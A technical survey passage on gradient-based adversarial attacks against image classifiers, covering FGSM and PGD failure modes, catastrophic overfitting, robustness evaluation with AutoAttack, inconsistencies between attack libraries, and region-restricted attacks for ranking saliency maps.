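PGD usually starts from a random δ within the limit, and a thorough attacker restarts it several times and keeps the most damaging result. For an L2 limit, each step follows the gradient rather than its sign, and the attacker shrinks δ back to length ε if it gets longer. A name like PGD-10 gives the number of steps. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tested their networks with 50 steps and 10 restarts, which takes 500 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

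Repeating the step takes more computation but can lower accuracy much further. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step towards the least likely class, the ordinary network's accuracy at ε = 16 fell from about 30% to 0.7%.

### Saturated losses

Even with many steps, an attack can stall if the loss gives it almost no slope to follow. With two classes, the gradient of the usual loss is

∇J = (1 − p) · ∇(z_wrong − z_right)

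where p is the probability of the correct class and the z's are the two logits. When the correct logit leads by 2, the factor 1 − p is 0.12. When it leads by 10, the factor is 0.000045. A positive factor does not alter any signs, so in exact arithmetic FGSM would be unaffected. In practice, slopes that are small enough round to zero, and FGSM then leaves those pixels alone.

Saturation is a bigger problem when you compare the sizes of gradients. Two images whose logits are equally sensitive to a region can have loss gradients that differ in size by a factor of more than 2,600, just because the classifier is more confident about one of them. Using the gradient of the difference between logits instead of the loss gradient avoids this.

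Saturation may explain an odd result from Kurakin and colleagues. Iterative FGSM, which raises the loss for the correct label, left the ordinary network with 25.9% accuracy at ε = 16, far above the 0.7% for the targeted version. The correct label was among the network's top five guesses for only 28.8% of images, so when it stayed in the top five, it was usually still the first guess. That would happen if the gradient vanished on the most confidently classified images and the attack never changed them. The targeted version would avoid this problem because the loss for the least likely class is high on such images, so its gradient does not vanish. Kurakin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

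### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when the gradient gives an attacker little useful information even though misclassified images lie close by. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images attacked afresh as it learns, can cause gradient masking when the attack takes only one step. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) points out that such training can reach a low training loss in two ways. The network can become robust throughout the allowed region, or its loss can become so curved near each image that the single step no longer finds a damaging perturbation.

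Tramèr and colleagues found the second outcome in an Inception v3 network trained on images perturbed by a single step towards the least likely class. They compared the network's one-step and multi-step perturbations using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine averaged 0.02, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3. The average gradient was larger than in the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss had not become flat.

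Perturbations computed on a different network, Inception v4, gave the adversarially trained network an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for perturbations from its own gradient. The one-step attack was therefore weaker with full access to the network's weights than without it. To correct for this, Tramèr and colleagues take a small random step before computing the gradient, which moves the calculation away from the sharply curved area.

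The ordinary, undefended network's cosine of 0.13 is far higher than chance would produce with so many pixels, but it is low enough that one-step and multi-step perturbations can look quite different.

Masking also misled the designers of many defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference and reported that seven relied on masking. They also described its typical symptoms, which other researchers turned into a checklist. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn that some masking does not produce these symptoms, so a defence that passes the checklist may still mask its gradients.

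### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained another Inception v3 on FGSM images. It correctly classified 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8, but only 76.6% of unaltered images.

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and a single step changes the image in such a simple, predictable way that the network can learn to infer the label from the change. When they trained and tested with steps towards the least likely class, which do not use the correct label, accuracy at ε = 8 was 73.4%, below the 77.3% on unaltered images. Iterative attacks also removed the effect, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. They therefore advise against using the correct label when testing robustness with FGSM, and suggest using the network's predicted label instead.

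But avoiding the leak did not make the network robust. A network trained on steps towards the least likely class scored 74.5% against that attack at ε = 8, but only about 3% when the attack took many steps.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues called a sudden version of this failure "catastrophic overfitting." They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. It correctly classified 85.18% of ordinary images and 0.00% of PGD images.

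In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found that around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it, fell from 0.95 to 0.05. At that level, a map of the input gradient is of little use, because adding faint random noise to the image would produce an almost unrelated map.

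Starting the FGSM step from a random point improves adversarial training. With a step of 10/255, Wong and colleagues reached 46.06% accuracy under PGD attack, close to the 50.69% from training with seven-step PGD, in about a fifth of the time. They thought the random start worked by making the training images more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to perturbations that change every value by exactly ε, as FGSM does. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so the extra variety was not needed.

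They argue instead that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter on average, which keeps it where the linear approximation is more accurate. Plain FGSM with its step reduced to 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with a random start (45.35% against 45.60%, with training stopped before any collapse in both cases). The random start only postpones collapse to larger ε, because networks trained with it still collapsed at ε = 10/255.

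Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced collapse even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace collapse to individual filters in deeper networks.

### Recent work on the cause

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, link the collapse to the norm. Their networks collapsed under L∞ training at 8/255 but not under L2 training at 32/255. They propose that collapse occurs when an L∞ attack is combined with a gradient concentrated in few pixels. They measure the concentration of a gradient g by (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which is roughly the number of values that contribute to it. For the gradient (6, −3, 2, 0), this is about 2.5 out of a possible 4.

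The perturbations compared under the two norms also differ greatly in size. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L∞ step of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, nearly 14 times the L2 limit of 32/255. Since shortening the step also prevents collapse, the stability under L2 may come as much from the perturbation's size as from its shape.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a chosen answer. The paper proposes that FGSM perturbations come to contain a pattern typical of each class, and that the network learns to respond to the pattern. This resembles Kurakin and colleagues' explanation of label leaking. Retraining a collapsed network on ordinary images restored some robustness, but the collapse tended to return. *Identifying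 and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) asks why training does not correct the problem. Pan saved a network's weights, and a running average of them, every 100 batches of training images. Within 100 batches, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. With the averaged weights, PGD-10 accuracy stayed at 44% to 46%.

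Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Training follows the slope of the training loss, so almost nothing pushes the weights back. Resetting the weights to their average whenever robustness dropped prevented lasting collapse in all of Pan's runs with a modified training method, but failed with plain FGSM training.

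These accounts are compatible because they address separate questions about when collapse happens, what the network learns, and why it does not recover. Most of the evidence comes from small images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse on ImageNet with plain FGSM training at an epsilon of 2/255 or 4/255. Collapse does not occur in a network trained only on ordinary images, although its loss can still saturate or curve.

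### Searching for the smallest perturbation

FGSM and PGD fix ε and search within that limit for the perturbation that most increases the classifier's loss. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, so ε is a result instead of a setting.

DeepFool, which Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, treats the classifier as linear near the current image. If the correct class's logit exceeds a rival's by m, and g is the gradient of that difference, the estimated distance to the boundary is m/‖g‖_q, where the q-norm is the dual of the chosen norm. For m = 0.77 and g = (6, −3, 2, 0), the estimated distance is 0.07 in L∞ and 0.11 in L2. DeepFool moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients, and repeats until the label changes.

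Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is positive until the wrong class overtakes the correct one, and the attacker searches for the smallest c that works. Because f uses logits, a confident classifier does not flatten it. The more recent attack in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) looks for the most confidently misclassified image within ε and keeps adjusting ε to bring the result closer to the boundary. It works for L0, L1, L2 and L∞ and needs few steps.

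The smallest distance at which a search finds a misclassified version of each image is enough to draw the whole accuracy curve, since the success rate at any ε is the share of images with a distance of ε or less. Unlike an FGSM curve, this curve can never rise as ε grows. It can still overstate accuracy, because the search may miss a closer misclassified image.

### What researchers use to test robustness now

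Current evaluations combine several strong attacks, usually through AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). AutoAttack runs two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one with the usual loss and one with a ratio of logit differences, which counters saturation. It also runs FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so is unaffected by gradient masking. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

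Results in Zhao and colleagues' paper show how much the choice of attack matters. All three columns describe ResNet-18 networks from one-step training on CIFAR-10. The first two columns are for the same random-start method before and after collapse, and the third is for a method that starts from perturbations accumulated earlier in training.

| Test | Random start, most robust stage | Random start, end of training | Accumulated start, end of training |
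|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 54.69% | 80.80% | 88.07% |
| FGSM | 34.31% | 76.62% | 80.03% |
| PGD-10 | 26.01% | 0.00% | 11.40% |
| PGD-50 | 17.85% | 0.00% | 3.74% |
| AutoAttack | 12.63% | 0.00% | 0.08% |

FGSM ranks the three networks in almost the opposite order to AutoAttack. Even before collapse, the accuracy it gives is nearly three times as high as AutoAttack's. Adding a few steps can also mislead. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as the network lost its robustness to ten-step PGD.

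RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank more than 120 defended models. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, because a fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) proposes choosing the attacks by automatic search instead of by hand.

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with the same limit on the number of network computations. For each image, they took the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack, and used these to draw a best-known accuracy curve. An attack scores 1 if its curve matches this one and 0 if it never succeeds within the range of perturbation sizes. Only a few attacks clearly outperformed the rest, and different implementations of the same attack gave noticeably different results.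 They also found five programming errors.

One-step training can now compete with multi-step training when evaluated with AutoAttack. Pan's method, which resets the weights, reaches 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it reaches 27.15%, 0.25 points above the multi-step reference, with roughly half the computation.

### When one step is enough

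One gradient computation is enough to measure the slope of the loss at the image. More steps would measure how the loss behaves at points further away. Two quick checks show how far from the image the slope still describes the loss. Halving ε should roughly halve the rise in the loss, and the gradients at a few random points within ε should resemble the gradient at the image. If either check fails, the slope is still correct at the image but does not describe the classifier across the whole allowed range.

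One step can also prove that a classifier is vulnerable, however crude the attack, if the altered image is within ε, keeps its true class and gets the wrong label. An FGSM step that is confined to one region and leaves the label unchanged proves much less, because the classifier may not respond to anything in that region, or the loss may be saturated, masked or curved. Calling the region or the whole model safe requires at least an attack with many steps and several starting points, preferably alongside one that does not use gradients.

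## Do the standard software libraries compute the same attack?

The standard libraries all add ε times the sign of the gradient under an L∞ limit, but under an L1 limit they use the same name for two different steps, one of which is really an L2 step. Even where the formula is the same, libraries differ in their defaults for the label, pixel scale and clipping, so two people who both report "FGSM at ε = 0.1" may have run different attacks.

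### The software in common use

Four Python libraries and two tutorials supply most of the ready-made code. ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

| Software | One-step attack | Norms | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | `fast_gradient_method` | L∞, L2, L1 | 4.0.0 |
| Foolbox | `LinfFastGradientAttack`, `L2FastGradientAttack` | L∞, L2 | 3.3.4 |
| ART | `FastGradientMethod` | Lp for any p ≥ 1 | 1.20.1 |
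| torchattacks | `FGSM` | L∞ | 3.5.1 |
| PyTorch tutorial | `fgsm_attack` | L∞ | January 2025 |
| TensorFlow tutorial | `create_adversarial_pattern` | L∞ | August 2024 |

ART, which the Linux Foundation hosts, has the most recent release of the four libraries, version 1.20.1 from July 2025 (pepy.tech, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*). Version 1.20.0 dropped support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet (NewReleases, *ART 1.20.0*), so scripts that use either may need an earlier version.

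The other three libraries change little. Foolbox's current release, 3.3.4, came out in 2024. The developers test it with PyTorch 1.10.1, from 2021, and TensorFlow 2.6.3, from 2022, although newer versions should generally work, according to PyPI's *Foolbox* page. The current torchattacks release on PyPI, 3.5.1, is from late 2023. CleverHans's code repository received no changes between April 2024 and September 2025, when Ecosyste.ms counted 45 open issues, and Snyk, a software security company, rates the project as inactive. An inactive library can still compute FGSM correctly, since the formula has not changed, but errors that users report may go unfixed.

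Foolbox's documentation lists no one-step L1 attack, only slower L1 attacks such as the elastic-net attack. Torchattacks supports L1 in FAB, the minimum-norm attack that AutoAttack also runs.

Foolbox's FGSM has also changed between versions. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) describes the first version, in which every attack tuned its own settings to find the smallest perturbation that fools a model. In version 2, FGSM still increased the step until the classifier made a mistake. In version 3, the user sets ε. The older attack could therefore find errors close to the image that a single larger step misses, as in Teymourian and colleagues' network.

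### Two versions of the L1 step

The best L1 step puts the whole budget on the value with the steepest slope. CleverHans's PyTorch code, which IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils* reproduces, computes this step as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every slope.
2. Find the largest one in each image.
3. Build a mask that is 1 wherever a slope equals that maximum and 0 elsewhere.
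4. Divide the mask by the number of ties, then multiply it by the signs of the slopes and by ε.

SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.optimization.gradient_processing* has the same calculation in fewer lines, but its function takes the maximum over its whole input, so it must be given one image at a time. Given a whole batch, it would put the budget where the slope is steepest in the batch and leave the other images unchanged.

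ART used to compute a different L1 step, dividing the gradient by its L1 norm and multiplying the result by ε. The resulting perturbation has an L1 size of exactly ε, which is within the limit, but it doesn't raise the loss as much as possible. A user reported this bug on GitHub in *L¹ FGM is wrong + extend to all p >= 1*. CleverHans has also been inconsistent. In version 2.1.0, its momentum attack, a multi-step method that accumulates gradients, divides by the L1 norm too.

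For g = (6, −3, 2, 0) and ε = 0.3, the two rules give:

| Rule | Perturbation | Predicted rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Budget on the largest slope | (0.3, 0, 0, 0) | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 |
| Gradient divided by its L1 norm | (0.164, −0.082, 0.055, 0) | 0.3 × 49 ÷ 11 ≈ 1.34 |

The 49 is the sum of the squared slopes, and the 11 is the sum of their absolute values. Dividing the gradient by any single number leaves its direction unchanged, so the second perturbation is an L2 step with a length of about 0.19. A picture of it would match the L2 picture except for overall brightness. Anyone comparing "L1" and "L2" maps made with this rule would find perfect agreement and might wrongly conclude that the choice of norm does not matter.

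On a full-size photograph, clipping can reverse the ranking. If the 150,528 slopes of a 224 by 224 colour image followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the steepest would be about 4.6. With the L1 budget of 20 that Shirian and colleagues used for ImageNet, the predicted rise would be 92 under the first rule and 25 under the second. But the first rule moves a single value by 20, and clipping keeps values between 0 and 1, so that value can move by at most 1 and the predicted rise falls to at most 4.6. The second rule moves each value by only about 0.0001 on average, so clipping reduces its predicted rise very little.

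The best step under both constraints would move the value with the steepest slope to the end of its range, then the next steepest, and so on until the budget ran out. CleverHans's one-step attack clips only at the end, and only if the user asks for it. Clipping then discards any part of the change that took the first value out of range, instead of applying it to the next value.

### What changed in ART 1.18.0

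According to the release notes reproduced in NewReleases' *ART 1.18.0*, PGD now supports all norms, and its gradient scaling is corrected for norms other than L2 and L∞. The notes do not mention the one-step attack.

Both entries cite a pull request (a proposed change to the code) by Élie Goudout on GitHub, *FGM and PGD: fix L1 and extend to Lp*. Goudout's summary says the change applies to both `FastGradientMethod` and PGD. In both, the pull request replaces the old L1 rule with one based on the single largest slope and adds a general formula for other values of p. This formula is equivalent to the one Balda and colleagues derived. The one-step attack therefore changed too, so its L1 results from before and after version 1.18.0 are not comparable.

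The correction did not change how PGD returns to the allowed set after a step. Goudout kept a quick approximate projection as the default and noted that users of the attack classes could not select the exact one. CleverHans also approximates the L1 projection, by shrinking every change by the same factor. If the limit is 0.3 and the changes are (0.4, 0.05), shrinking gives (0.267, 0.033), whereas the nearest allowed point is (0.3, 0). Shrinking never returns a changed value to zero, so L1 perturbations from many steps can be less sparse than they should be. A one-step attack that starts from the original image does not need this projection.

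Attacking a small linear classifier shows which L1 rule an installed version uses. The classifier has four inputs, all set to 0.5, and two classes with logits 0 and 6x₁ − 3x₂ + 2x₃. The attack targets the first class with an L1 limit of 0.3. The gradient is a positive multiple of (6, −3, 2, 0), so the perturbation should match one of the two rows in the table.

### The scale of ε

Most classifiers receive pixel values that have been normalised from the 0 to 1 scale by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. In the PyTorch tutorial, Inkawhich uses a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081. The code computes the gradient on the normalised digit, converts the digit back to the 0 to 1 scale, adds the perturbation, clips the result, and normalises it again. If the code added ε = 0.1 to the normalised digit instead, the brightness would change by only 0.031, and the classifier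 would appear far more robust.

The gradient with respect to an original pixel value equals the gradient with respect to the normalised value divided by that colour's standard deviation. Because the standard deviation is positive, the division doesn't change the gradient's sign, so FGSM can use either gradient. If the three colours have different standard deviations, skipping the division changes the proportions of an L2 perturbation and can change which value an L1 attack selects. An early release of Foolbox corrected how gradients passed through preprocessing, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*.

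TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* scales pixels to the range −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1. Its smallest nonzero ε, 0.01, is therefore 0.005 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 1.3 brightness steps out of 255. The attack library MindArmour (MindSpore, 2019) defines ε as a proportion of the data range, so the pixel scale doesn't change its meaning. But MindArmour's `FastGradientMethod` limits the L2 norm by default, whereas the class of the same name in CleverHans 2.1.0 defaults to L∞.

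### Clipping

Torchattacks' FGSM requires images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and always clips its output to that range. CleverHans clips only if the user supplies limits. Without them, its perturbed images can contain pixel values outside the valid range.

Clipping on the wrong scale is worse than not clipping. In a digit normalised as in Inkawhich's tutorial, the black background has a value of −0.42 and the white ink 2.82. Clipping these to 0 and 1, which correspond to brightnesses of 0.13 and 0.44, produces a faint grey digit. This happens even at ε = 0, so any resulting loss of accuracy would look like an effect of the attack. Since version 3.3.3, Foolbox's attacks check that their input lies within the model's stated bounds.

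### Evaluation mode

Dropout and batch normalisation, two common kinds of layer, behave differently in training than in use. During training, dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation rescales each layer's values with statistics from the current batch. Inkawhich's network has two dropout layers, at rates of 25% and 50%, and the tutorial switches the network to evaluation mode before attacking it.

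In training mode, dropout gives a different gradient each time for the same image, and batch normalisation makes one image's gradient depend on the other images in its batch. A map of sensitive regions would then partly reflect random noise or unrelated images. Foolbox warns users who pass it a PyTorch model in training mode, whereas MindArmour itself puts the network into training mode when it sets up the attack.

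### Labels, logits and batches

CleverHans attacks the predicted label unless the user supplies another, to avoid the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described. Torchattacks requires the user to supply a label, and both tutorials use the true one. If the classifier already gets an image wrong, attacking the predicted label moves the image away from that wrong answer and can accidentally produce the right one, which raises the measured accuracy. Inkawhich's code avoids this by counting such images as errors without attacking them.

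The loss function must also match the network's output, which may be logits or probabilities. Torchattacks and CleverHans's PyTorch attack (reproduced in IRT SystemX's *Coverage for robustAI/advertrain/dependencies/cleverhans/fast_gradient_method.py*) both use a loss that takes logits and applies the softmax itself. If the network already ends in a softmax, the software applies it twice without an error message.

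Applying the softmax twice does the most damage in targeted attacks. With two classes and a target probability of 0.001, the correct loss multiplies the gradient of the logit difference by 0.999. The double softmax multiplies it by about 0.0015, nearly 700 times less. The gradient's direction doesn't change with two classes, but with more classes the double softmax also changes the weight of each rival class, so some signs can flip.

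Both of these attacks average the loss over the batch, which divides each image's gradient by the number of images in the batch. This doesn't change the gradient's signs or direction, but it makes gradient sizes incomparable between batches of different sizes. For example, if 10,000 images are processed in batches of 64, the last batch holds only 16, and its gradients are four times too large relative to the rest.

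Averaging the loss over the batch can also shorten CleverHans's L2 step. The code divides the gradient by its length, but never by less than 0.000001, to avoid dividing by zero. A confidently classified image might have a gradient of length 0.00005, which is above this floor. In a batch of 100, averaging reduces the length to 0.0000005, so the step is only half of ε. If the gradient is exactly zero, the L2 code leaves the image unchanged, while the L1 code stops with an error because the perturbation fails a size check. Summing the loss instead removes the dependence on batch size, although saturated gradients can still fall below the floor.

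### A one-step attack on a region

The pseudocode below attacks one image, x, which has label y and pixel values from 0 to 1. The mask is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside.

```
model.eval()
loss(v) = cross_entropy(logits of model(normalise(v)), y)
g = gradient of loss(x) with respect to x
g = g * mask
if norm is Linf:  d = sign(g)
if norm is L2:    d = g / sqrt(sum(g * g))
if norm is L1:    d = 0 everywhere, except sign(g[i]) at i = argmax(abs(g))
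x_adv = clip(x + eps * d, 0, 1)
predicted_rise = sum(g * (x_adv - x))
actual_rise = loss(x_adv) - loss(x)
```

If the gradient is zero everywhere inside the mask, the code should return the original image and record that this happened, because the L2 line would otherwise divide by zero. Comparing the last two values shows whether the gradient still predicts the loss accurately at this ε.

To restrict an attack to one region, the code has to mask the gradient before it uses the norm to compute the step. With g = (6, −3, 2, 0) and a region that excludes the first value, an L1 attack with ε = 0.3 should change the second value by −0.3, for a predicted rise of 0.9. If the code computes the step for the whole image and then masks it, it erases the only change, and the region appears to have no effect. The same mistake in an L2 attack with ε = 0.14 reduces the predicted rise from 0.50 to 0.26.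 The order makes no difference under L∞, so the mistake can go unnoticed until someone changes the norm.

### What a report must state

Because implementations differ, the name of an attack is not enough for others to repeat an experiment. They also need:

- the library, its version and the function, or the code itself;
- the norm and ε, with the pixel scale on which ε applies, and for L1 the rule that distributes the budget;
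- the limits for clipping, and the size of the perturbation that remains afterwards;
- the loss, whether it takes logits, whether the software sums or averages it over a batch, and which label it uses;
- the exact model weights, the resizing and normalisation of the images, and confirmation that the model was in evaluation mode;
- any random start, with its seed, since Foolbox's one-step attacks offer one as an option;
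- the mask, the number of values inside it, and whether the code applied it before scaling the step;
- the images, and what any percentage is a percentage of.

The last item can change the main reported figure. At ε = 0.3, Inkawhich's classifier mislabels 83.5% of all 10,000 digits, while the attack succeeds on 83.2% of the 9,873 digits that the classifier labels correctly without it.

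## How can an attack be used to compare image regions?

An experimenter can compare regions by confining an attack to each one in turn and recording how much the classifier's output changes. For small perturbations, the largest possible rise in the loss is the perturbation limit ε times the dual norm of the gradient inside the region, so the ranking depends on the norm. On the same image, a large region with small gradients can rank first under an L∞ limit, while a small region with large gradients ranks first under an L2 limit.

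### The procedure

A region-restricted attack uses a mask to mark the pixels the attacker may change. The mask can be a grid cell, a patch of similar colour from a segmentation program, the outline of an object, or the top-ranked pixels of a saliency map. The attacker sets the gradient to zero outside the mask before computing each step, and any random start must also stay inside the mask.

The experimenter can attack each region at a fixed ε and record the rise in the loss. This gives every region a number, although saturation makes the numbers hard to compare between images. A change of label is easier to interpret, but at a small ε, attacking most regions will not change the label, so those regions tie. The smallest ε that changes the label separates them. A binary search finds it by testing the middle of a range of ε, continuing in the lower half if the label changes and the upper half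 if it does not, until the range is narrow.

A different test perturbs the whole image and then removes the perturbation from one region at a time. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) did this on ImageNet photographs, using cells of 13 by 13 pixels. A cell scored highly if removing its perturbation raised the logit of the true class and lowered the logit of the target class. Across 5,000 adversarial images, the size of the perturbation in a cell tracked this score least well for iterative FGSM, because the sign function makes it perturb every pixel. The test measures what the perturbation in one cell adds to the perturbation in all the others, so a cell can score near zero because the rest is already enough to fool the classifier, even if an attack on that cell alone would succeed.

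The target class matters too. In one example, an attack changed an image's classification from "flatworm" to "knot". Confining the attack to the region most typical of the flatworm increased the largest L2 distortion in the perturbation map from 0.25 to 1.2, because the pixels that raised the score for "knot" were elsewhere.

### How the norm can reverse a ranking

Let g_S be the input gradient with every entry outside region S set to zero. The dual-norm rule for whole images then applies to the region:

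largest first-order rise from S = ε · ‖g_S‖_q

Suppose region A has 100 values with a slope of 1 each, and region B has 4 values with a slope of 10 each.

| Limit on the perturbation | Score of a region, per unit of ε | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Sum of the absolute slopes | 100 | 40 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared slopes | 10 | 20 |
| L1 | Largest absolute slope | 1 | 10 |

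Region A is 2.5 times as sensitive as region B under L∞, half as sensitive under L2, and a tenth as sensitive under L1.

The smallest successful ε can rank the regions differently under different norms because each norm measures the same perturbations differently. Suppose the slopes are now those of the difference between two logits, and the attacker has to shift this difference by 2 to change the label. This takes a change of 0.02 in all 100 values of region A, or 0.05 in all 4 values of region B. Each of these perturbations is the smallest that works in its region under all three norms, though under L1 it ties with others. A's perturbation is smaller than B's in L∞ (0.02 versus 0.05), but larger in L2 (0.2 versus 0.1) and L1 (2 versus 0.2).

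The norms also differ in how regional scores combine when an image is divided into non-overlapping regions. Under L∞, the scores add up to the score of the whole image, so each region's score can be expressed as a share of the total. Under L2, the squared scores add up to the square of the whole image's score. Under L1, the whole image's score equals that of its highest-scoring region.

### What dividing by area does

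Large regions score higher under L∞ because every extra value adds its full slope to the score. If slopes are about the same size everywhere, a region with 100 times as many values scores 100 times as high under L∞ and 10 times as high under L2. Under L1, a larger region scores higher only because its steepest slope tends to be steeper. For normally distributed slopes, going from 100 values to 10,000 raises the expected maximum by about half.

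Dividing the L∞ score by the number of values gives the average absolute slope, which is 1 for A and 10 for B. The L2 score must instead be divided by the square root of the number of values, which gives the same two figures. Dividing it by the full number would overcorrect and favour small regions.

Rahnama and Tseng, in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, correct for area in a related way. They run an L2 attack on the whole image and keep only the most strongly changed values, which are the 15% at each end of the distribution of changes. They then divide the number of these values in each segment by the segment's size. On ImageNet, a ResNet-34 network had 7% accuracy when the attack was limited to these values and 88% when it was limited to the other 70%.

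Dividing by area removes the advantage of size, but makes the score depend on how tight the mask is. If a looser mask around B takes in 96 values with zero slope, B's average falls from 10 to 0.4, below A's, even though the classifier has not changed. Unlike a total, an average measures the sensitivity of a typical pixel, so it leaves out the combined effect an attacker can get by changing every pixel in the region.

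Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found much less disagreement between norms than the example suggests in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*. They divided photographs into a square grid and attacked many combinations of cells, measuring the size of the perturbation needed to reach a target class. A cell's score is its Shapley value, a weighted average of how much the required perturbation shrinks when the attacker may also use that cell. The important cells were similar for L2 and L∞ attacks, although the perturbations themselves looked very different. The cells all have the same area, which removes the main cause of the reversal, so the agreement may not extend to masks of unequal size, such as an object and its background.

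### Robustness-S

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, turned the smallest successful ε into a general test for saliency maps. For a classifier f that gives image x the label y, they define the Robustness-S of a set of pixels S as

ε*_S = min ‖δ‖ₚ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y and δ = 0 outside S

A low value means that a small change inside S is enough to alter the label. Using this value to measure importance assumes that a small perturbation of only the important pixels can alter the prediction, and that perturbing only the other pixels affects it less.

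The assumptions lead to two criteria for a set S_r of pixels that a saliency map marks as relevant. Robustness-S_r, measured by attacking only the pixels in S_r, should be low, and Robustness-S̄_r, measured by attacking only the remaining pixels, should be high. To score a whole ranking of pixels, Hsieh and colleagues take the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 45% as the relevant set, plot both values against the size of the set, and compute the area under each curve.

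Computing the exact minimum is intractable for modern networks, so it is estimated with PGD and a binary search, using 100 PGD steps and resetting the perturbation outside S to zero after each one. The estimate is an upper bound, because the true minimum can't be larger than a perturbation that works. A low Robustness-S_r is therefore solid evidence, since the true value can't be higher, but a high Robustness-S̄_r may just mean that PGD failed to find a small enough perturbation of the remaining pixels.

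### Searching for the best set

The criteria can also generate explanations. The simplest method, Greedy, starts with an empty set and keeps adding whichever pixel most improves the chosen criterion. It misses pixels that matter only in combination. For example, if a network recognises a cat by either of two ears, perturbing one ear may have little effect unless the attacker can also perturb the other.

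Greedy-AS (for "aggregation score") deals with this by testing pixels in random groups. In each round, it draws 5,000 random subsets of the pixels not yet chosen and measures the criterion for each subset together with the pixels already chosen. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the criterion from which pixels are present. The coefficients estimate each pixel's average contribution, and the method adds the best 5% of pixels to the set.

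Hsieh and colleagues tested the rankings on 100 random images per dataset, using the L2 norm. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet for ImageNet. In the table, integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one. Leave-one-out blacks out parts of the image one at a time, and SHAP estimates the average effect of blacking out a pixel across many combinations of other pixels.

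| Ranking | MNIST, rest attacked (higher is better) | MNIST, relevant set attacked (lower is better) | ImageNet, rest attacked (higher is better) | ImageNet, relevant set attacked (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 82.81 | 31.62 | 43.97 |
| Input gradient | 88.00 | 91.72 | 27.13 | 45.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 85.98 | 91.97 | 26.01 | 46.28 |
| Greedy | 83.57 | 171.56 | 21.16 | 58.45 |
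| SHAP | 75.48 | 101.49 | 18.25 | 60.02 |
| Leave-one-out | 74.14 | 104.38 | 22.29 | 58.46 |
| Random order | 64.44 | 193.75 | 17.98 | 56.11 |

Greedy-AS has the best score in every column, as expected, since it was designed to optimise these scores. The plain gradient comes close. On ImageNet, it does not differ significantly from Greedy-AS in the statistical sense when the attack is on the relevant set, and it takes 0.024 seconds per image instead of 136. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the gradient does well because it needs no reference value to represent a missing pixel.

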